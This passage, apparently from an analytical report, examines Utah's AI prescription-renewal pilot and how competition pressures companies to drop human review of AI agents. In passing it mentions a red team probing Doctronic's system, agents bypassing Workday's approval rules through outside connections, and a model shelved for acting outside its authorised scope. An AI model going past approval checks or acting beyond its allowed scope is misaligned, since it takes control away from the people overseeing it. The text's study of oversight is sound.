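The agreement covers 192 medicines. Some, such as melatonin and vitamin E, carry little risk. The list also includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and medicines that need routine laboratory tests. However, the list includes metformin, a diabetes medicine, and several statins, which lower cholesterol, although the same memo explains that kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins.

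### From 250 patients to 250 prescriptions per group

The signed agreement planned three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 250 | every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | the next 1,000 | every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first step harder. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to phase two, and the state must still approve the move. Axios had already reported this threshold in January.

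The Office doesn't define the groups there. If they are the nine classes in the agreement's list, such as cardiovascular medicines and mental health, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance. This improves on the original rule, under which reviews for 250 patients who mostly wanted blood pressure pills could have allowed unreviewed renewals of blood thinners. But the same problem remains within each class. The cardiovascular class has about 40 medicines, so 250 prescriptions average about six per medicine, and the rarer ones may not appear at all.

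Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review them all.

The pilot has become stricter so far. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October a physician still had to approve every renewal. The state has also removed two medicines from the list: butalbital, for headaches, and flecainide, for irregular heartbeats.

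### How often physicians agreed

In the results that Utah published from the first months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Origo adds that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They thought the AI was right to be cautious in 69% of the cases it held back, and too cautious in the other 31%. For every 1,000 requests, this means:

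| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| hold back (280) | 193 | 87 |

The 65 requests are the ones that matter for safety, because the AI would have sent them to the pharmacy if it had been working alone. They aren't a count of injuries, since a physician may only have wanted a blood test first, and two physicians would sometimes disagree about the same request too. Origo also cautions that the results cover a limited number of cases and rely on reports from physicians in the program.

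About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated the seriousness of the disagreements on a published scale and found none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. These results are reassuring about the pilot as it runs now, but physicians were stopping the renewals they disagreed with, so the results are little evidence of what would happen without that check.

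The Office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience, support in several languages and more thorough medical histories. It had put off measuring most benefits until later phases.

### The rule of three

If physicians review 250 renewals in one group and find no serious error, the true error rate may still be above zero. The **rule of three** estimates how high it could plausibly be. When n cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, which is 1.2% for 250 cases.

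To see where the rule comes from, suppose each renewal has an independent chance p of a serious error. The chance that 250 renewals contain none is (1 − p)^250. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.19%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The true rate may be far below the bound, but 250 clean cases can't establish that. They are fairly good at exposing a system that makes serious errors in one case out of 100, and nearly useless against rarer ones:

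| True rate of serious errors | Chance of 250 clean cases | Expected errors in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 61% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 10 |

To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, physicians would have to review 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error. A pilot of this size can't do that, so the state has to rely on other protections against rare harms, such as leaving the most dangerous medicines off the list.

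The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If Utah's reviewers missed two thirds of them, as physicians did in the simulation with drafted patient messages, 250 cases without a *noticed* error would be compatible with a true serious error rate of about 3.6%.

The cases should also be independent, which is less likely under the new threshold because it counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI fails to learn that a patient has developed kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. So 250 prescriptions from 100 patients provide less information than 250 from 250 patients.

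Another 1,000 clean cases in phase two would lower the bound to 3/1,250, or 0.24%. But by the time a physician finds a mistake in this phase, the patient may have been taking the medicine for days. In phase three, when physicians sample 5–10% of renewals, any given error has at least a 90% chance of going undetected in the monthly review. The state would then depend mainly on patients and pharmacists to report problems.

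### The Medical Board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained in their letter that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, notice side effects and check that the medicine still works, and that a patient who keeps renewing without such a review may spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

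The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer to the fear of immediate harm, but it doesn't address the Board's objection to unreviewed renewals in the later phases.

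Another objection, quoted in Drug Topics (2026), is that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, while a pharmacist can. A physician reviewing the request on a screen can't measure it either, so this weakness exists even in phase one.

In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. Going without medicine is also dangerous, and the Office cites an estimate linking 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing a medicine, including cost and forgetfulness, and easier renewals would help with only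 some of them.

The Office conceded that its comparison was incomplete, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and past records matter most in long-term illness. It considered letting Doctronic renew prescriptions only for patients who share their medical records or accept a free telehealth visit. But about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and this requirement could exclude the people who most need easier access. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept the visit, and note their reasons if they decline.

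The memo proposed stricter rules for some riskier medicines. Before renewing apixaban, for example, the AI should ask about signs of bleeding and planned surgery, and send the case to a physician if any answer is yes. The patient should also see a physician after about 90 days.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that agreement between the AI and the reviewing physicians, even 99% of the time, does not by itself establish that the AI is safe to use alone. If the AI never asks about bleeding and the physician works from the answers it collected, both may approve the same dangerous renewal, which will count as a success in the pilot.

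The Board has since gained more influence. It now has an AI working group that reviews proposals and meets regularly with the Office. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state is bringing in more outside expertise.

### Who is responsible for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, patients keep their right to sue. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and Doctronic must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims itself.

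Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now tells the public that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

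The named physician's position is less clear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible for these tools "are untouched". But in the agreement, the state promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a provider who is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. A patient could still sue this physician, but the state has given up one way to discipline someone who lends their name without checking anything. In phase three, one physician's name could appear on thousands of renewals that no physician has read, much like the signatures on Cigna's denial letters.

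Utah also can't waive federal law. AP reports that the Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and that some experts think Doctronic's AI does so. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the agency for permission.

### What to decide before a pilot starts

Before a trial starts, a company should write down what the agent may do, what staff will measure, and which results would lead it to widen, pause or end the trial. If it waits for the results before deciding what counts as success, it can justify nearly any conclusion.

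Doctronic's agreement is strong on the first of these and weak on some of the rest. It names every permitted medicine and lists what the company must report, including how often physicians agree with the AI. But it doesn't say how high that rate must be. A later pilot in Utah, in which a company called Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments, has firmer conditions:

| Decision | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
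|---|---|---|
| permitted actions | renew listed medicines without changing the dose | prescribe certain acne creams and gels to adults |
| condition for less review | 250 prescriptions per group, then state approval | at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops in hundreds of cases |
| condition for pausing | the state may change or cancel the pilot, with no set trigger | any severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach brings back full human review |
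| end | after 12 months unless the state extends it | after 12 months unless the state extends it |

A hard stop is a rule that blocks the AI from treating someone, for example because she is pregnant. Counting missed hard stops separately is wise, because a 95% agreement rate counts a minor disagreement over a skin cream the same as a dangerous prescription. Doctronic's 91% on recommended renewals would have been below Nolla's threshold.

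Physicians who approve by reflex would also help the company reach its 95% target. The state could guard against this by having physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation, or by adding known errors to the queue, as Hsu and colleagues propose for banks.

The manufacturer from the invoice example could plan its trial with ten suppliers in the same way. The agent is allowed to answer queries about existing invoices and refund up to $500, but it cannot change bank details. For every query, a clerk works out the right refund without seeing the agent's answer. If 300 queries pass without a serious error, the company adds more suppliers. If any payment goes to an unknown account, a person approves every refund until the company has found the cause. A second such payment ends the trial.

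Ten suppliers send about 40 queries a month, so collecting 300 would take seven and a half months. A manager who wants an answer after three months will have only 120 queries, and even with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 2.5%. The company can wait, include more suppliers while a clerk still checks every refund, or knowingly accept the greater risk.

A pilot without an end date can become permanent because nobody decides to stop it. Doctronic's agreement was due to expire in October 2026. In late November the Office still gave that date in its public answers and said it would have to decide on any continuation, but it did not announce a decision.

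### Why a good result may not last

The people and tasks in a pilot are rarely typical. The Office says it doesn't know how Doctronic's users differ from other patients. They may be healthier and comfortable with technology, or they may have no doctor and illnesses that nobody has checked for years. Summer Yue's test inbox similarly misled her because it was smaller than her real one.

Results from a different task can mislead even more. Doctronic's proposal to the state cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription. The pilot's 91% measures something slightly different from the 99.2%, but it is a much better guide to renewals.

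Users may also behave differently later. Few people attack a small pilot in one state, but more will have a reason to try once a service can send prescriptions to pharmacies without a physician's approval. An outside team that tried to trick Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, although the Office thinks typical users face little risk.

Staff also usually pay more attention during a trial. Doctronic's physicians know that the state receives their agreement rates every month. At Axos, the five to seven testers work on agents as their main task, while the employees who receive the finished version have other jobs. A company that wants to know how an agent will perform in ordinary use should let some of these employees try it alongside their usual work before the trial ends.

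The agent can also change after people have approved it. Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly update its guidelines. These updates may well improve the AI, but the 250 reviewed prescriptions will have come from an older version, and the agreement doesn't require new reviews after an update. Repeating all 250 would be expensive. A cheaper first check would be to run every new version on the old cases, especially those where physicians disagreed with the AI, and return to full review if it does worse.

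## How competition loosens the limits

Nearly every limit described so far slows work or adds expense. Clerks read drafts, engineers wait for approval to merge, and patients wait for a physician. If one company accepts the delay and expense and a competitor doesn't, the competitor may answer sooner or charge less. The cautious company then has a reason to drop the limit even though its agent is no safer than before. Writers on AI made this argument years before companies had agents to restrict. It explains some of what companies have done since, but they have often loosened limits for simpler reasons.

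### Should an AI advise or act?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned about the dangers of powerful AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part of his criticism in which he asked why the group assumed that such an AI would act on its own. He suggested that it could instead work like Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

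In his account, a "tool" and an "agent" both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Most software keeps calculating an action separate from carrying it out, so a programmer can leave out the second step. This amounts to a suggest-only limit for AI in general.

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He thus proposed a response to a race but didn't show that one wouldn't happen. He also expected some limits to loosen. For example, a tool that had to ask before collecting data could skip particular reviews once experience had shown that those steps worked as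 intended.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that systems that act will beat systems that only advise because they are faster and learn better.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step in a process limits how much the other steps can speed it up. If a human step takes a share h of the original time, and the rest becomes s times faster, then

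overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision a trading program makes. Speeding up the program can therefore never make the whole process more than twice as fast.

The same happens more slowly in an office. Suppose a clerk needs nine minutes to write a reply and one minute to check it. An agent that writes the reply in six seconds makes the whole process about nine times faster. Checking then takes up 91% of the time instead of 10%, and dropping it would make the process another 11 times faster. So the same one-minute check looks like a bigger obstacle as the agent gets faster.

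But Amdahl's law describes how long one reply takes. A company can hire more reviewers and send out as many replies as it likes, each delayed by a minute. A trader can't accept such a delay, because the opportunity may be gone within a fraction of a second. In most office work, the reviewers' wages probably matter more than the delay.

Gwern also argues that keeping people involved eventually makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players may consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. But chess suits the argument unusually well because every game has a clear result. Players soon find out when their own judgment has stopped helping, while a company may not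 discover a wrong refund for months.

According to the argument about learning, an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run, and can always decide not to act. Even if this is right, it concerns how developers build and train AI. A company can still limit a model that learned by acting to writing drafts. A coding agent can also run tests and correct its own work inside a sandbox, which gives it much of the benefit of acting without access to live systems.

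For competition to push companies into removing human approval, four things have to be true:

- Removing approval saves a meaningful amount of time or money.
- The saving is larger than the losses from errors that a reviewer would have stopped.
- Customers reward the company that makes the saving.
- Law, insurance and customers' own requirements don't cancel it out.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but thinks the pressure will always be there.

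### When review pays for itself

Reviewing an item is worth the money if

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of reviewing one item

In a hypothetical example, a clerk who costs $60 an hour spends 45 seconds reviewing each draft, at a cost of $0.75. If 2% of drafts are wrong and the clerk catches 60% of those, review saves money when the average error costs more than $62.50, which is $0.75 / (0.02 × 0.6).

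| Error rate | Catch rate | Review pays if the average error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | $62.50 |
| 0.2% | 60% | $625 |
| 2% | 13.6% | about $276 |
| 0.2% | 13.6% | about $2,757 |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. In the last row, where the agent is more reliable and its reviewers are less attentive as a result, the possible loss must be 44 times as large to justify the same 45 seconds of review.

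Review time matters just as much. At 20 minutes per code change, each review costs $20. If 2% of changes contain errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, review saves money only when the average error costs more than about $1,667. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to cut review in software than in short letters. The manufacturer that sends 5,000 replies a year spends only $3,750 on checking them, an expense that is unlikely to affect whether it survives.

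Delay is a further cost, and it is the one that depends directly on competitors. If an item waits t hours for review and each hour of waiting costs v, review pays when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of review + t × v

Suppose the manufacturer also has an agent that drafts price quotes for customers, and each quote waits two hours for a clerk to review it. While other manufacturers take a day to answer, each hour of delay costs only about 10 cents per quote in lost orders, and review saves money if the average error costs more than $79. When competitors start answering within minutes, each hour of delay might cost $2 per quote, and the average error would have to cost more than $396 for review to save money.

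If a wrong quote costs the company $200 on average, it was right to review its quotes before and, on these numbers, would be right to stop now. The only reason is that its competitors have changed, since its agent still makes the same errors.

The company could also shorten the queue, since a quote spends nearly all of the two hours waiting and only 45 seconds with a clerk. If a second clerk, who does other work between quotes, cuts the wait to 15 minutes, review pays for itself above about $104, and the company can keep it.

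### The loss that a company rarely sees

The average cost of an error can mislead a company when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $20 each and the other one, a leak of confidential customer data, costs $500,000. The average is about $520, so review easily pays for itself, provided the clerk catches the leak as often as the small mistakes.

But at a 2% error rate, it takes 50,000 drafts to produce 1,000 errors. A company that handles 5,000 drafts a year should expect one such leak per decade and has about a 90% chance of avoiding one in any given year. In a year without a leak, the average loss in its records will be $20, and a sensible manager may conclude that the clerk is a waste of money.

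Competition makes this worse. If 20 companies stop reviewing, about 18 of them will have a clean year. They will have lower costs than the companies that kept their clerks, and their accounts won't show that they took a larger risk.

The company also may not pay for the whole leak. If $480,000 of the damage falls on the customers whose data got out, the company's average loss is only about $40. Review then isn't worth $0.75 to the company, although it would be worth far more to the company and its customers together.

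Unlike human review, access restrictions take work mostly at the start. A programmer blocks the agent from opening the customer database once, so the effort per draft falls as the agent writes more. Competition therefore gives companies the most reason to loosen limits that need a person for every item. They have less reason to remove an access restriction, unless the agent needs that access to do its job.

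### Productivity with and without approval

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a Stanford study based on interviews with executives and project leaders, grouped 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations by how people supervised the AI. The median productivity gain was 71% where the AI did at least 80% of the work alone and people handled exceptions, compared with 30% where a person approved every output.

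The gap doesn't show that a company could go from 30% to 71% by dropping approval. As Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, companies mostly left the AI alone on high-volume tasks with recoverable errors and required approval for regulated or high-stakes work. Their results by function show how much the task matters:

| Function | Usual supervision | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| IT operations | people handle exceptions | 90% |
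| field service | a person approves each output | 80% |
| customer support | people handle exceptions | 71% |
| clinical documentation | a person approves each output | 66% |
| coding | person and AI work together | 54% |
| claims processing | people handle exceptions | 50% |

Field service with approval gained more than claims processing without it. To find out how much it loses by requiring approval, a company would have to split one task at random between the two arrangements, then subtract the cost of any additional errors from the gain from removing approval.

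The study also includes only successful deployments and relies mainly on the companies' own reports. A company that removed approval and suffered an expensive failure would probably not be in it. The group with the most autonomous agents, which also had a median gain of 71%, contains only ten cases. The study gives two different periods for its data, one ending in January 2025, so some of these cases may involve much older agents than companies use now.

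One logistics company decided that fewer checks were good enough. It receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year, which seven employees used to process. Its new system is 85% accurate and needs only two employees. The president said the developers could keep improving it, but "what we care is immediate cost saving" and clearing the backlog. If 15% of the invoices contain a mistake, that is at least 15,000 a year. The company may well be right to accept this, since a wrong line on a repair bill is usually cheap to fix. But its reason was the cost of labour, and the study mentions no competitor.

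### Where rivals did matter

A call-centre company in the same study faced competitors built around AI from the start. Its customers began to expect AI as standard, and it charged them by the number of human agents they used, which AI was reducing. The company extended its AI from helping staff to resolving customers' problems from start to finish. It credits AI with more than 20 new contracts, or 30 by another count in the study.

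This is the clearest example of Gwern's argument, because the company let its AI act partly to keep up with rivals that already let theirs act. Pereira and colleagues don't report how many problems the AI resolved wrongly, so it isn't clear whether customers got better service or only faster service.

An insurance services company also won business by being faster, but kept its reviewer. Drafting a contract used to take weeks and now takes four hours, with a lawyer overseeing the result. A partner at the private equity firm that owns the company said it might have lost the contract at the old speed. Even if the lawyer's check takes one of the four hours, removing it would save little compared with the weeks already saved.

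The pressure can also come from inside a company. Pereira and colleagues found that legal, HR, risk and compliance departments were the most frequent source of resistance to AI projects, at 35%. They recommend "mandates, not persuasion". When companies tied AI adoption to pay and relieved these departments of blame for failures, legal and HR staff found ways to help. The researchers count this as progress, and some of the objections may have been excessive. But part of a compliance officer's job is to stop some projects, and if her bonus depends on adoption, her approval is weaker evidence that a project is safe.

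Employees can get around limits too. A semiconductor manufacturer in the study found that its staff were using 1,500 or 1,600 different AI tools, and doctors elsewhere adopted transcription software without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. So if a company tightly restricts its official agent, its staff may paste the same data into an unofficial one.

### What agents on the market allow

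Many companies buy an agent instead of building one, so how much it can do at first depends on the seller's default settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025 and rates their autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes.

Thirteen of the 30 were products for automating business tasks. Employees usually set these up by choosing what starts the agent and what it may do. Once running, the agents often worked at L3 to L5. In six products, an event such as a new email could start the agent, which then finished the task without anyone's involvement.

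A company can stop approving an agent's actions without deciding to. In HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use for sales and marketing, agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it. A company might approve every action during a trial and then set the agent to start automatically, when no one is there to review what it does.

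Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 agents. For seven of the business products, they found options for setting up safeguards but no isolation. They relied on public information and didn't test the products, so some agents may have protections that their makers don't describe.

The index is weak evidence that limits are loosening, because it is a snapshot and the previous edition used different criteria. It also excluded products that couldn't do most of a task independently, so it doesn't show how many companies still use simpler assistants that only write drafts.

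### SAP and Workday

SAP and Workday, which sell finance and personnel software to large companies, both now promise agents that do more on their own. TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* reports that SAP is moving from a "human in the loop", where the AI needs approval to continue, to a "human on the loop", where people monitor it as it works. Balaji Balasubramanian, who runs SAP's customer experience business, described the change in TechTarget's *SAP rolls out customer experience AI agents assistants*. Roche (2026), in *SAP Shifts CX Strategy Toward Orchestrated, Outcome‑Driven AI Systems*, reports that the products SAP launched in May 2026 are meant to replace scattered AI assistants with autonomous systems that run whole business processes.

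Monitoring is a weaker limit than approval because a person watching a dashboard may see a wrong refund only after the money has gone. As TechTarget points out, the dashboard may also show that the agent completed a step but not whether the step made sense.

SAP still requires human approval for some actions, though. In CIO&Leader's *How SAP Is Building AI Agents*, SAP's Sudhakar Singh says that agents should have less autonomy where the risk is higher, and that they pause before high-risk actions until an authorised user agrees. SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, told FutureCIO that company policy requires human oversight of every use of AI. Both statements can be true if "oversight" includes monitoring, but a customer would need to know which actions still require a person's approval.

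Workday has started to call its products "autopilots" instead of "copilots", according to Hindustan Times' *Everything AI does must have the right guardrails*. Its president of technology, Gerrit Kazmaier, dismisses assistants that make everything "10% better" and wants processes to improve tenfold. People would spend more time reviewing outcomes and handling exceptions. ITPro reports that Workday's Sana agent uses connections that can both read and change records in other companies' software.

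Workday also warns customers about agents that bypass its rules. In one demonstration, a user who reached the data through an outside connection could see the chief technology officer's salary and move a salesperson to an engineering team without triggering any approval. Workday sells the alternative, so it has a reason to make outside connections look dangerous, but the problem is real because a rule that exists only in one program doesn't protect a copy of the data elsewhere.

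Neither SAP nor Workday gives rivalry as its main reason. Workday promises "fewer clicks, fewer handoffs". SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, explains the company's new direction as a focus on business results, according to Computer Weekly's *Sapphire 2026* (2026). Rivalry may still have played a part, since companies seldom announce that they are following a competitor. SAP and Workday compete for many of the same customers, and each would find it hard to sell an assistant that waits for approval if the other offered one that finished the job without it.

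### Competition, convenience or better agents

These explanations predict different things. If competition is the cause, companies should loosen limits after a rival does, mostly where customers can compare speed or price. If the cause is that people find the limits annoying, companies should loosen them even where they have no rival. If the cause is that agents have improved, companies should have measurements showing fewer errors before they change anything.

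| Change | Best-supported reason | Evidence that rivals mattered |
|---|---|---|
| the call-centre company lets AI resolve problems alone | customers expected what competitors offered | strong |
| the logistics company cuts invoice staff | labour costs and a backlog | none reported |
| Claude Code users exempt commands from approval | constant interruptions | none reported |
| Anthropic makes auto mode the default | tests in which the classifier beat human reviewers | indirect, through its claim of higher output |
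| SAP and Workday sell more autonomous agents | promised convenience and business results | plausible but indirect |

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI developers make their systems more agent-like because this makes business sense and users want it. Convenience can also create competitive pressure. Once one company's customers get used to an agent that finishes a task overnight, competitors whose agents stop to ask a question at 10 p.m. lose sales.

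Surveys show that large companies are using more agents, but not that more companies are profiting from them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on earnings was 37%, about the same as the year before.

This slightly weakens the claim that companies must adopt agents or fall behind, because the advantage should show up somewhere. It may take time to appear. Competition could also pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices, so companies would need agents to keep up but earn no more than before. Or companies may be copying each other without knowing whether agents help. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. Also, a company that scales up agents may still require a person to approve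 what they do.

Deloitte's 2026 survey of 3,235 business leaders found that only about one company in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Only 20% said AI was already increasing their revenue, although 74% hoped it would, according to Pereira and colleagues. Emarsys' *Enterprises let AI run faster but humans still hold the reins* reports a survey in which 79% of leaders said their organisations had clear safeguards, including points where a person must approve. Emarsys belongs to SAP and sells marketing software. The two surveys also asked different questions, and a company can have a clear rule about approval but no system for checking that it works.

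In another McKinsey result that Pereira and colleagues cite, 65% of the companies that got the most out of AI had set rules for when a person must check its output, compared with 23% of the others. The rules may have helped, or successful companies may just be better organised in general, but the rules evidently didn't stop them from succeeding.

### Who pays for the mistake

Courts can make a company bear losses that would otherwise fall on its customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy didn't allow claims after the trip.

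In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only answered questions, but it would be odd if a company were responsible for what its chatbot says and not for a payment its agent makes.

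Liability is a limited incentive when the sums are small. C$812 was about US$600, well above the $62.50 per error at which the clerk's review pays for itself. But if only one customer in 50 with such a complaint takes it to a tribunal, the expected cost is about $12 per error, and the company saves money by leaving the answers unreviewed. Liability works best where losses are large enough for people to sue or where many customers can sue together, as Cigna's patients are trying to do.

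Insurance can strengthen this incentive or weaken it. A company has less reason to check its agent's work if its policy covers every mistake the agent makes, and more reason if the policy excludes those mistakes and the company must pay for them itself. Since January 2026, Verisk's standard policy wording for American insurers has included optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An insurer can also require human approval or tighter access rights as a condition of cover.

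Insurers see many more errors than any one company they insure. In the earlier example, a company could expect one serious leak in ten years. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would see about 100 leaks a year, enough to notice that companies without review have more leaks and to charge them more. The insurer can do this only if it asks how each company supervises its agents and checks the answers.

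Regulation has a different effect because it can apply to every competitor at once. Doctors in the Stanford study must review each clinical note that AI writes, since the notes are legal documents. A hospital doesn't fall behind its competitors by following this rule if they have to follow it too. The rule does less good if some companies can satisfy it with a quick signature, because those that review properly are then at a disadvantage.

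### Companies that kept their limits

Some customers want a person to check the work. A financial services company in the Stanford study uses AI to write marketing material, and people do the final 20% of the work. Campaigns that used to take seven weeks now take six hours. The head of strategy at the company that supplies the AI said he couldn't run a large campaign with an error in it. Having people finish the work hardly puts the financial company at a disadvantage, although it expects them to do less as the AI improves.

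Caution greatly slowed AI work at a large American bank. Its rules forbade sending data outside its own systems, which ruled out most modern AI. The bank built software that replaces names and account numbers in a customer's question with invented ones, sends the question to an outside model, and restores the real details in the answer. An executive said that projects there take "multiple years", while a technology company in the study redesigned its customer support with AI in six months.

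That difference is probably the study's best estimate of how much strict limits can delay a company, but slow procurement and a culture shaped by past trouble with regulators also contributed to it. In return, the bank can now use outside models for questions about customers' accounts and reuse the same protections in its next project. The study doesn't report whether the bank lost any customers in the meantime.

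Incidents have led other companies to restore limits or add new ones. After its outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. OpenAI paused training and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, even though its competitors could still release their own models. OpenAI gave up revenue, but a model that acts outside its authorised scope could also have driven customers away, so caution may have served its commercial interest too.

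None of these cases involves a company that kept human approval, lost business to a rival without it, and then dropped the requirement. The Stanford study was unlikely to find one because it selected successful projects. The insurance services company comes closest to a test, and it won contracts while a lawyer still checked each one. But it had cut the work from weeks to hours. If a company's competitors had all done the same, it would have more to gain by reducing the time its lawyer spends checking.
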